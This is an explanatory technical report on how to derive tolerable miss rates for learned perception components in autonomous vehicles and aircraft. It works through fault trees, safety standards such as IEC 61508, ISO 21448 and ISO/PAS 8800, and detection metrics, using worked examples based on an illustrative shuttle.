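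3. The target allows one collision, so it allows ten misses in 100,000 demands, or 1 in 10,000.

As a formula:

tolerable miss rate = tolerable collisions per hour ÷ (demands per hour × share of misses that nothing else averts)

= 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻² × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴

By this standard, the 2% miss rate in the shuttle's invented test is 200 times too high. The earlier draft requirement of 1 in 1,000, which was not based on a safety target, is ten times too lenient.

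"Demand" has a narrower meaning here than before. The shuttle finds somebody at the crossing twice an hour, or 200 times in 100 hours, but only one of those 200 approaches counts as a demand, on the assumption that on the other 199 the person would wait or get clear whatever the shuttle did. An engineer who entered two demands an hour and left the other figures unchanged would get a tolerable miss rate of 1 in 2 million. The budget therefore needs a written definition of a demand, and testers have to measure the miss rate on the same kind of event, because people who dart out between parked cars are probably harder to detect than people standing at the kerb.

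The next table shows what happens when an assumption is wrong by a factor of ten.

| What turns out to be true | Miss rate that meets the target | Struck pedestrians if developers build for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| People step out once per 10 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| People step out once per 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |
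| Other protections avert nothing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Other protections avert 99 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |
| People step out once per 10 hours, and other protections avert nothing | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 hours |

A target ten times stricter would likewise lower the permitted miss rate to 1 in 100,000. Because the factors multiply, errors in the same direction compound quickly. In the last row, the fleet of 1,000 shuttles would hit 40 people a year instead of one every two and a half years.

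The operator can use recordings to count how often people step out. The share of collisions that other protections avert is much harder to establish, because it must be known specifically for the cases the recognition function has missed. Suppose the distance sensor works nine times in ten overall, but the recognition function's misses cluster in heavy rain after dark, when the sensor works only half the time. Half of the misses then lead to a collision, and the tolerable miss rate falls to 1 in 50,000.

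### Sharing the budget with a fault tree

The figure of 1 in 10,000 also uses the whole error budget for the recognition function, leaving no allowance for a late decision or a failed brake. Engineers divide the budget using a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes on the branches below. An "and" gate means all the causes must occur together, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An "or" gate means any one cause is enough, so small probabilities roughly add.

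The top event in the shuttle's fault tree is a struck pedestrian. This happens only if somebody steps out, *and* the shuttle does not brake in time, *and* the other protections fail. The shuttle does not brake in time if the recognition function misses the person, *or* the decision function chooses wrongly, *or* the brakes fail. Engineers might divide the permitted 10 failures in 100,000 demands into 6 for recognition, 3 for decisions and 1 for the brakes. They can change these shares as long as the total stays the same.

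McDermid and colleagues at the University of York separate the two learned parts in a similar way. They use one analysis to look for errors in the system's picture of its surroundings that could lead to a hazardous decision, and another to look for decisions that would be undesirable even if the picture were perfect. Each analysis produces its own safety requirements.

### Pai's aircraft braking example

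Pai carries the derivation through to a trained network, for an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a restricted area. A camera films the airport surface, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs, and a simple program decides from a series of images whether to confirm a sign. Pilots still watch for signs, so the safety assessment treats a failure of the alert as minor and permits one failure per 1,000 flight hours.

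The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert, either an alert without a sign or a missing alert. The events below it are malfunctions of the flight warning system and the braking controller, along with other hardware failures. The controller can malfunction because the learned component produces a false positive or a false negative. Pai corrects an earlier assessment that treated a missing alert as a complete loss of the function, because an alert can be missing while all the equipment is running.

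Aviation fault trees normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. For software, the guidelines instead prescribe how rigorous the development must be. Pai departs from this practice by assigning a failure probability to the network. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, but some images appear more often than others, so its wrong answers also have a frequency.

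The earlier assessment allowed the learned component 4 failures per 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so Pai uses half that rate, or 2 failures per 10,000 signs.

The next step converts this figure into a miss rate per image. At the highest taxiing speed, about 15.4 metres per second, an aircraft needs roughly 66 metres to stop, including three seconds for the pilot to react. The system has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which by this rough calculation leaves about 1.2 seconds. The network examines twelve images in the time available, and the program confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, then

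probability of failure = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The budget of 2 in 10,000 is used up at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives about 1 failure in 20,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can thus be good enough, because the program combines twelve attempts.

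The permitted error per image depends heavily on the assumption that errors on different images are independent. Successive images of one sign look much alike, so a network that misses a dirty sign once will probably miss it again. If all twelve images failed together, the probability of failure would be 1 in 10, which is 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says that the formula serves only to set the requirements and that testers must check the finished component on real image sequences, including against the original limit. This is a fair answer, but it means that meeting the per-image figure proves little, even when the error is estimated from the 26,393 independent samples that Pai calculates for this purpose.

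The fault tree includes false positives, but the final requirements don't account for them. Pai derives the requirements only for cases where a sign is present, and leaves false positives in single images to future work. He concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. For illustration, suppose the network also reports a sign in one in ten images that contain none, again independently. The program would then confirm a false sign in about 1 in 1,850 groups of twelve images. Ten minutes of taxiing contain about 500 such groups, so the crew would get a false alarm on roughly every fourth flight. Requiring more than six detections would reduce these alarms, but the network would then have to miss fewer real signs. According to Pai's curves, the tolerable miss rate per image falls from about 0.18 when the program needs five detections to about 0.09 when it needs seven.

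### From an assumed error rate to an accident probability

Popov and colleagues calculate in the opposite direction, from assumed failure rates for the parts of a driverless car to the likelihood of an accident. Their model car is always in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 metres per second, and braking for a hazard or not. They take the rates at which the car moves between states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. While a hazard is present, the car may respond correctly, overlook it for a while or have an accident, which counts as serious at high speed and minor at low speed.

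| Assumed failures | Serious accident within 9,100 hours | Minor accident within 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, decisions are perfect | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, decisions are perfect | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |
| Decisions fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵, perception is perfect | 1.2% | Just over 2% |
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, decisions fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵, or twice that after a late detection | 1.8% | 3% |

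Accident probability is proportional to the probability of perception failure, as in the shuttle's budget. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends far more on the decision function than on perception. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because perception failures are expressed as a probability per hazard and decision failures as a rate over time. A tenfold change in either assumed value would change which function matters more, or by how much.

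The perception result also depends on how often an overlooked hazard leads to an accident, which nobody has measured. In the recordings, cars braked many times an hour, so a car that overlooks one hazard in 1,000 would overlook hundreds in 9,100 hours. An accident probability of 0.1% is possible only if almost all of these end harmlessly. This factor corresponds to the "nine in ten" of the shuttle's budget but is far more favourable. Popov and colleagues say that the accident rate after a hazard may be impossible to measure accurately, so they try a range of values.

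Whether the results are good enough depends on the target. Popov and colleagues cite a German average of one accident in 100,000 hours, which would mean about a 9% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours. Every case in the table is below that. Yet they call the car's safety modest, because people drive hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatal accidents. The model does not distinguish fatal accidents from other serious ones, so it cannot be used to determine which comparison is right.

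Such a model is more useful early in a design, when developers have to divide an error budget without crash data. They can use it to find where an improvement would help most, which in this example is perception at high speed between intersections.

### Safety integrity levels and why they fit learned components badly

Conventional engineering has an established way to turn risk into requirements. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

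| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand figures apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the per-hour figures apply to all others. People step out once per 100 hours, so the shuttle needs the per-hour figures. Its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 demands is equivalent to one miss in a million hours, which is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Using the per-demand figures by mistake would put it on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, two levels too high.

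Cars have their own grades, from A to D, under ISO 26262. The grade depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it, though the illustrative shuttle has no driver.

Adler and Klaes (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the SIL approach can hardly work for learned components. A standard such as IEC 61508 links each level to tables of development and testing methods, from which the developer chooses. Those methods suit software that people write line by line. Committees could draw up new tables for machine learning, and the new methods should be as effective as the old ones at the same level. Nobody can check that, because the standards have no measure of how well a method prevents software faults. The failure rates in the SIL table apply only to random hardware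 faults, and all software faults count as systematic.

Their other objection is that learned classifiers make too many errors. SIL 4 allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, while Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. This objection is weaker than the one about effectiveness, because it compares errors on single inputs with failures on whole demands. Pai's example shows how a network with an error rate of 1 in 10 could meet a limit of 2 in 10,000, provided its errors are independent enough. The objection about effectiveness does not depend on such assumptions. It also matters in practice, because the SIL failure rates cover hardware faults, which Popov and colleagues expect to contribute less to accidents than any other source of error, such as a badly trained perception network.

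Adler and Klaes propose that developers make a separate argument each time, in an assurance case (a safety case is one kind), and write down its assumptions. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the argument assumes that the camera can detect this heat through their clothes, and the operator may have to restrict what the workers wear.

### How the newer standards respond

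ISO 21448 (2022 edition) fits a pedestrian detector better than ISO 26262, the other main car standard, because such a detector usually fails without any malfunction. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska et al. (2026) compare the standards against five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor performance on new inputs and lack of robustness, and find that ISO 26262 covers none of them. ISO 21448 and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 both cover performance on new inputs.

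ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in 2024. Its table of contents, in the preview from ISO (2024), includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what developers should use to derive an AI component's safety requirements:

- the functions it must perform;
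- the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have allotted to it;
- a definition of its possible inputs;
- desired safety properties;
- safety analyses of the AI system;
- weaknesses that show up in operation.

A tolerable miss rate would reach the AI developers through the allotted safety requirements, so someone must derive it first. The last item lets the team revise the requirements when experience contradicts an assumption.

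For industry in general, ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives guidance but sets no requirements. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes the report's classification. Its six usage levels run from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. Its three technology classes depend on whether developers can apply existing safety methods fully, partly or not at all.

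Flehmig and colleagues designed their own system for level D. It forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, and a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. The illustrative shuttle could be designed for level D only if a simple sensor could stop it safely without the pedestrian detector. For systems whose AI needs safeguards, the report suggests a conventional backup, a supervisor that limits the permitted actions, or several learned components that vote.

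Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is being developed because existing general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, the document covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Developers are to use it together with the existing standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Later in 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still found no finished standard on the subject.

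### What the York survey found

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) reviews research on how developers write these requirements. Both researchers work at the University of York, where Hawkins helped develop two guides to building safety cases, one for whole autonomous systems and one for their learned components. They found that neither guide explains in detail how to write a safety requirement for a learned component, how to judge it, or how to show that it follows from the system's safety requirement.

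Researchers in the survey regard "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can specify fully, and even one person's labels can vary. In one experiment, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their labels matched only 81% of the time. If the labels behind the shuttle's test were that inconsistent, a measured miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean very little.

One response is partial specification, in which developers write down the properties they can define and accept that the list is incomplete. For instance, they might describe a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe figure. Another proposal is to use human sight as the standard, so that if a driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the learned component should too. Testers can measure this, but human sight is an imperfect standard because people also miss pedestrians in the dark.

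Other researchers require the data itself to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Judging these properties requires a reference to compare the data with, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that provides one, a list of concepts from the application. They also found few concrete methods for tracing a requirement through to a trained network, especially when developers keep retraining it. Pai adds that the survey does not address how to derive a component's required performance from a safety objective for the whole system, which he attempts to do with his own method.

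High recall does not prove that a component is safe, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins also point out. They cite a proposal to make performance figures more cautious by accounting for the number of test cases, how well the test data cover the possible situations, and whether the component's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

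## How is the quality of pattern recognition measured?

Developers of recognition functions seldom publish the kind of figure that an error budget produces, such as one missed pedestrian in 10,000 demands. They usually publish average precision, a score for how well a detector's boxes match the boxes people drew on the same recordings.

### From overlapping boxes to average precision

A detector reports each object as a box, with a type such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. To decide whether a report is right, testers compare its box with the reference box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

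IoU = |D ∩ G| ÷ |D ∪ G|

D is the detected box and G is the reference box, also called the "ground truth". The required overlap varies between benchmarks. Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday pictures, sets it at 0.5, and KITTI, a collection of road recordings, at 0.7.

Suppose the illustrative shuttle's detector places every box 30 centimetres too far forward. Seen from above, a pedestrian's box might measure 60 by 60 centimetres. The detected and true boxes then share 0.18 square metres and together cover 0.54, so the IoU is 0.33. The detection counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as a miss. A car's box of 4.5 by 1.8 metres with the same error has an IoU of 0.88 and counts as correct.

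For this reason nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore, uses the distance between the centres of the boxes instead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that, with a limit of 2 metres, an object reported 2.1 metres from its true position counts as a miss, although a real vehicle might still respond to it properly. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

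To get average precision, testers rank all reports by confidence and accept them one by one, starting with the most confident. Each step gives a value for recall and one for precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

where P(R) is the precision at recall R. For example, a recording shows four pedestrians, and the detector makes four reports. In order of confidence they are right, right, wrong and right, and the fourth pedestrian never appears in a report. Precision is 100% up to a recall of 50%, and 75% at a recall of 75%. The area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all object types.

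Average precision summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, whereas a vehicle in service uses only one. It also does not account for where objects are. Suppose a recording contains nine parked cars and a child standing in the vehicle's lane. One detector finds everything except a parked car 60 metres away. Another finds all the cars but misses the child. Neither raises a false alarm, so if testers score all road users together, both have a recall of 90% and an average precision of 0.9. Scoring each type of road user separately would reveal this difference, but a detector that missed a child in the lane would still score the same as one that missed a child behind a school fence.

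### Weighting errors by danger

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, multiply a conventional score by factors for danger and delay. The metric comes from the University of Tübingen. It is older than its posting date suggests, because the researchers last opened its web references in June 2020. For detection alone, it amounts to:

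safety score = ½ × (accuracy + overlap) × collision factor × delay factor

Accuracy here is one minus the ratio of total errors (misses plus false alarms) to real objects. Overlap is the average intersection over union (IoU) of the matched boxes, with stricter requirements for close objects.

For the collision factor, a program predicts where everyone will be during the vehicle's braking time plus 10%. An undetected object that comes closer than a set safety distance counts as critical. The program then estimates the impact speed and assigns 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for probable death. The worst case in each frame determines the factor. The delay factor is 1 if the detector reports an object within 0.1 seconds of it becoming critical, and falls to 0 when the delay reaches the braking time.

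In one KITTI scene, with speeds that the researchers raised to produce a collision, a detector found five of nine objects without a false alarm. Its precision was 100% and its recall 56%, but it missed a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score was 0. Over longer KITTI recordings, the new score changed the ranking of two detectors:

| Detector | Mean average precision | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
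| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 |

These figures show that the choice of score matters, but they do not show that the new ranking is better, because Volk and colleagues did not compare the scores with collisions. In a simulated rural scene, RRC found only 14% of the objects and still scored 0.79, near the top of the "very good" class. That score may be fair, since the scene had only two objects and one was distant and irrelevant to safety, but a reader could not infer the low detection rate from the score alone.

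Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, revised the metric at the same university, partly because some of its factors measured almost the same thing. They give each object a weight:

weight = criticality × severity

For vehicles, criticality depends mainly on the time to collision, which is the time until two road users would meet if neither changed course or speed. Criticality is almost 1 when this time is one second and almost 0 when it is four seconds. Pedestrians can turn abruptly, so a pedestrian walking at normal speed has a criticality of 1 anywhere within about 5 to 6 metres of the vehicle. In the final score, the worst case counts sixteen times and the second worst four times, so many easy detections cannot hide one grave error. The metric also covers lane detection, because an undetected car in the next lane matters more if the vehicle has misjudged where its own lane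 ends.

The severity of hitting a pedestrian comes from a statistical model based on real accidents. With speed V in km/h and age A in years, the probability of serious injury is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.9893 − 0.0013 V² − 0.0286 A))

At the shuttle's 20 km/h, the formula gives a probability of serious injury of about 45% for an 80-year-old and 10% for an 8-year-old. Gamerdinger and colleagues treat any probability below 50% as no predicted harm to the person and assign it a severity in the lowest range. A collision that seriously injures almost half of the 80-year-olds involved would therefore count as nearly harmless. The formula also rates overlooking a child as less serious than overlooking a pensioner, which many people would reject. These choices may be defensible, but they are value judgements, even though the score looks technical.

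Gamerdinger and colleagues report that, on the DeepAccident data set, their metric identified dangerous errors that ordinary scores missed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such metrics describe encounters between vehicles and neglect how unpredictably pedestrians and cyclists move. It proposes a criticality measure based on that uncertainty.

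### Measuring an error by the braking it causes

Kaul and colleagues avoid hand-made danger classes by expressing errors in physical units. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid it. If the object stands still, the formula is:

required braking = v² ÷ (2 × (distance − v × reaction time))

The illustrative shuttle, which takes half a second to respond, must decelerate at 0.9 metres per second squared to stop for a pedestrian 20 metres away. The required deceleration is 3 metres per second squared at 8 metres, which is the shuttle's limit, and 4.8 at 6 metres. The score for a miss is the highest required deceleration reached while the detector fails to detect the object. The score for a phantom object is the average unnecessary deceleration multiplied by its duration, which gives the speed lost.

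The researchers applied these measures to three detection systems on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, another collection of road recordings. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for critical errors. The results also showed that comparing systems only by their number of errors can be misleading. On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more total loss of speed.

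Not all errors above the thresholds are dangerous either. The program that selects possible collisions uses no map or lane information, so it includes oncoming cars on the other side of the road. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated as critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter test kept only 2% of the misses, but it might overlook collisions caused by a later turn. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using their measures to find errors worth inspecting, not to certify safety. Their published comparison covers cars and trucks but not pedestrians.

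### Scoring errors by their effect on the vehicle's plan

Planner-based metrics go a step further and ask whether an error would change what the vehicle does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded car trajectories. Given a map and a list of objects, it predicts where a car will be over the next four seconds, as probabilities on a grid of 30-centimetre squares. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

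PKL = Σ (over future moments) Σ (over squares) p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability of a square given the true objects and q its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0.

For example, a simplified shuttle can only stop or drive on. Given the true objects, its planner assigns a probability of 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the child in the lane, these probabilities become 10% and 90%, and the divergence is 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car, they might become 89% and 11%, and the divergence is 0.0005.

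In tests on nuScenes, the planner-based score's penalty rose when Philion and colleagues removed closer or faster vehicles from the detections, while the benchmark's own score hardly changed. They then picked 75 scenes in which the two scores differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and asked online workers to choose the more dangerous set. Of the 730 responses, 79% agreed with the planner-based score. Comments suggested that some participants had misunderstood the task, and the study measured what people consider dangerous rather than what leads to crashes.

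In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether detectors with better scores also lead to better driving. They trained eight types of lidar detector and kept two versions of each, one from halfway through training. They then ran each of the 16 versions in the same simulated car, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The table shows the correlation between each detection score and the driving outcomes, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

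| Score calculated from recordings | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Difference between the ends of planned paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Both planner-based scores did worse than plain average precision. Weighting average precision by closeness to the vehicle raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96, the best result, but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

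These results count against relying on planner-based scores alone, as Schreier and colleagues conclude, but less strongly than they appear to in the table. The study measured distances between planned paths and did not test PKL itself, and all the cars used the same planner. With 16 detectors, the correlation of 0.77 has a rough 95% range of 0.44 to 0.92. Including half-trained versions also widens the differences in quality, which makes high correlations easier to get. Average precision might predict collisions much less well among several good detectors.

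A more basic objection is that the score depends on the planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues that the score may change drastically when developers switch planners, and proposes measuring the error in metres to the nearest surface of the object instead. The score is also circular, because if a planner ignores people standing at the kerb, a detector can miss them all without penalty. It suits a developer who has a finished decision function and wants to know which recognition errors affect it, but two companies with different planners cannot compare their results.

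The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore counts a detection as unsafe if it places the object too far beyond its true position. A vehicle that overestimates the distance to a pedestrian may not stop in time, whereas underestimating it makes the vehicle stop early.

### Ten misses in a row

Most of these scores are calculated from single frames, but a vehicle captures many frames of the same person. Suppose the shuttle's detector examines ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 1 frame out of 100. If it missed ten frames in a row, the shuttle would travel for one second, or 5.6 metres, without detecting the pedestrian. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing all ten frames in a given second is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If the errors are fully correlated, so that the detector misses either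 all ten frames or none, the probability is 1 in 100.

In a simple model of the cases between these extremes, each miss is followed by another with probability q, so the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × q⁹.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 90% | About 1 in 260 |
| 100% (fully correlated errors) | 1 in 100 |

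All four detectors have the same miss rate per frame, so this rate cannot show whether the shuttle stays within its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 demands.

Real recordings contain runs of misses too long to be plausibly explained by independent errors. In a nuScenes scene that Kaul and colleagues examined, the BEVFusion system failed to match a vehicle ahead in its own lane for 38 labelled frames, or about 19 seconds. Its recall for cars on that data set was 60%, so if each frame had an independent 40% chance of a miss, 38 misses in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵. On Argoverse 2, the same system failed to match a vehicle almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds. Some of these misses may be reports of the vehicle in slightly the wrong place, which the 2-metre matching rule rejects. Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as examples and did not measure the correlation over the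 whole data set, so the typical value of q is still unknown.

Whatever hides an object in one frame usually persists into the next, as with the dirty airport sign in Pai's example. *EMPERROR* (2024), a program that generates realistic detection errors to test planners, also accounts for how errors correlate with an object's position relative to the car, with features of the map, and across groups of objects. For example, a detector that overlooks one child in a school group in dark coats may well overlook the others.

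The practical remedy is to count encounters instead of frames. For the shuttle, testers would record whether the detector reported each pedestrian at least 12 metres before the crossing, and the length of the longest gap in detection after that. Counting this way accounts for the correlation between frames, but it leaves testers with far fewer cases, since a thousand frames may show only five people.

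### Stated confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A decision function can allow for doubtful reports if the stated confidence is honest. A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of its reports with a confidence of 80% are right. To measure this, testers sort the reports into groups of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of reports in the group) × |share that are right − average confidence|

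Suppose the shuttle's detector makes 4,000 reports with 60% confidence, of which 2,400 are right, and 1,000 with 90% confidence, of which 700 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so the average weighted by number of reports is 0.04. This average is small even though the detector is overconfident in the reports the vehicle would trust most. The measure also doesn't count missed people, because a detector assigns no confidence to an object it doesn't report.

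Differences in calibration can distort comparisons between detectors. Kaul and colleagues accepted every report with a confidence of at least 0.1 from all three detectors. Among cars on Argoverse 2, 86% of BEVFusion's reports were correct, against 46% of AB3DMOT's. The researchers explain that the same threshold affects the detectors differently because they are calibrated differently, so they decline to name a winner.

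A system that is well calibrated on familiar images may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones, such as a picture of a person in a carnival costume. A novelty detector can flag unfamiliar images, and its quality depends on both the share of unfamiliar images it flags and the share of familiar images it flags by mistake. Researchers often combine these rates into one number, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

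The combined figure does not show how often false alarms would occur. At ten frames a second, the shuttle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a novelty detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar frames would raise 360 false alarms an hour. The operator would have to require several alarms in a row before treating a scene as novel, and whether that helps depends on how strongly errors in successive frames are correlated.

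The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a list of properties for military AI from the European Defence Agency, includes calibration and the ability to identify unfamiliar data among its measures of reliability. It also lists resistance to deliberately altered inputs, which is a matter of security. Like the ISO/IEC standards, the list sets no required levels.

### Coverage of situations

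Testers also need to report which situations their tests have covered. Situation coverage divides the operating conditions into a grid and gives the share of cells that the tests include. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to faults and disturbances that affect a vehicle's camera.

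They start with 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment and interaction with other parts of the vehicle. Each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or severe enough to impair detection. The six factors in the use group have 144 combinations of states, of which 108 make sense. The other four groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24 combinations.

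Each cell then supplies the conditions for a requirement. In their example, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away, under the conditions of that cell. Some cells cannot have such a requirement. If severe scratches are by definition those that impair detection, no detector can be expected to work normally with them, and the requirement should be that the vehicle detects the damage and stops operating.

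The size of the grid is a larger obstacle. Covering each of the five groups separately takes 252 situations, but covering all their combinations takes about 80 million, even without varying the pedestrians, clothes or streets. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical cells to future work and present no test results. Full coverage would also give little information about the miss rate, since a cell counts as covered after a single test. *Dependable Environment Perception*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS's account of its work, describes new coverage measures as a research goal.

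### Robustness to weather

The simplest measure of robustness to weather is recall in bad weather divided by recall in clear weather, but the ratio of the miss rates is more informative because the recall ratio can mislead. If the shuttle's recall falls from 98% to 88% in fog, the recall ratio is about 90%, but the miss rate rises from 2% to 12%, so the shuttle misses six times as many people.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, measured how weather affects a whole driving system. A simulated car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They combined three roads, three steering programs and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. When the simulator supplied the true positions, the car completed all 54 safely. With learned camera software, it completed all 9 scenarios under clear skies and failed in all 45 with fog or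 rain, by hitting the car ahead or leaving the lane.

Only the source of the positions changed, so the failures were clearly due to perception. The experiment doesn't show how often rain causes failures on real roads, because the researchers looked for weather in which the software failed.

### Perception contracts

Miao and colleagues then tried to make the same car safe without retraining its camera software. Their method uses a perception contract, which specifies, for every true situation, the set of reports that the recognition function may give. The contract has to meet two conditions:

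- Conformance: in every situation and environment covered, the function's actual report belongs to the permitted set.
- Correctness: if the decision function acts on any report in the set, the vehicle remains safe.

The conditions are h(x, e) ∈ M(x), and f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every y in M(x). Here x is the true situation, e is the environment, h is the recognition function, g is the decision function, and f is the vehicle's motion. M(x) is the set of recognition results permitted in situation x, and R is the set of situations in which the vehicle can still stay safe.

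Suppose the illustrative shuttle's decision function brakes as soon as the reported distance is 12 metres or less, and the shuttle needs 8 metres to stop. When the pedestrian is 8 metres away, the contract can therefore allow the reported distance to be up to 4 metres too long, but it cannot allow a missed detection. Reports that are too short only make the shuttle brake early. Such a contract bases the permitted error on what the vehicle needs, which average precision cannot do.

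A moving vehicle has no access to the true situation, so it cannot check the contract directly. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract, using a program that estimates from each report the set of true situations that could have produced it. The program picks the riskiest situation in the set, and the decision function acts on that one. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true situation. To build the sets, they trained a neural network on about 5,000 pairs of reports and true positions to output a range of possible answers.

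The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe. These trips took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car did not avoid danger just by driving very slowly. In the other 12 scenarios, the true situation was sometimes outside the estimated set, so the proof no longer applied.

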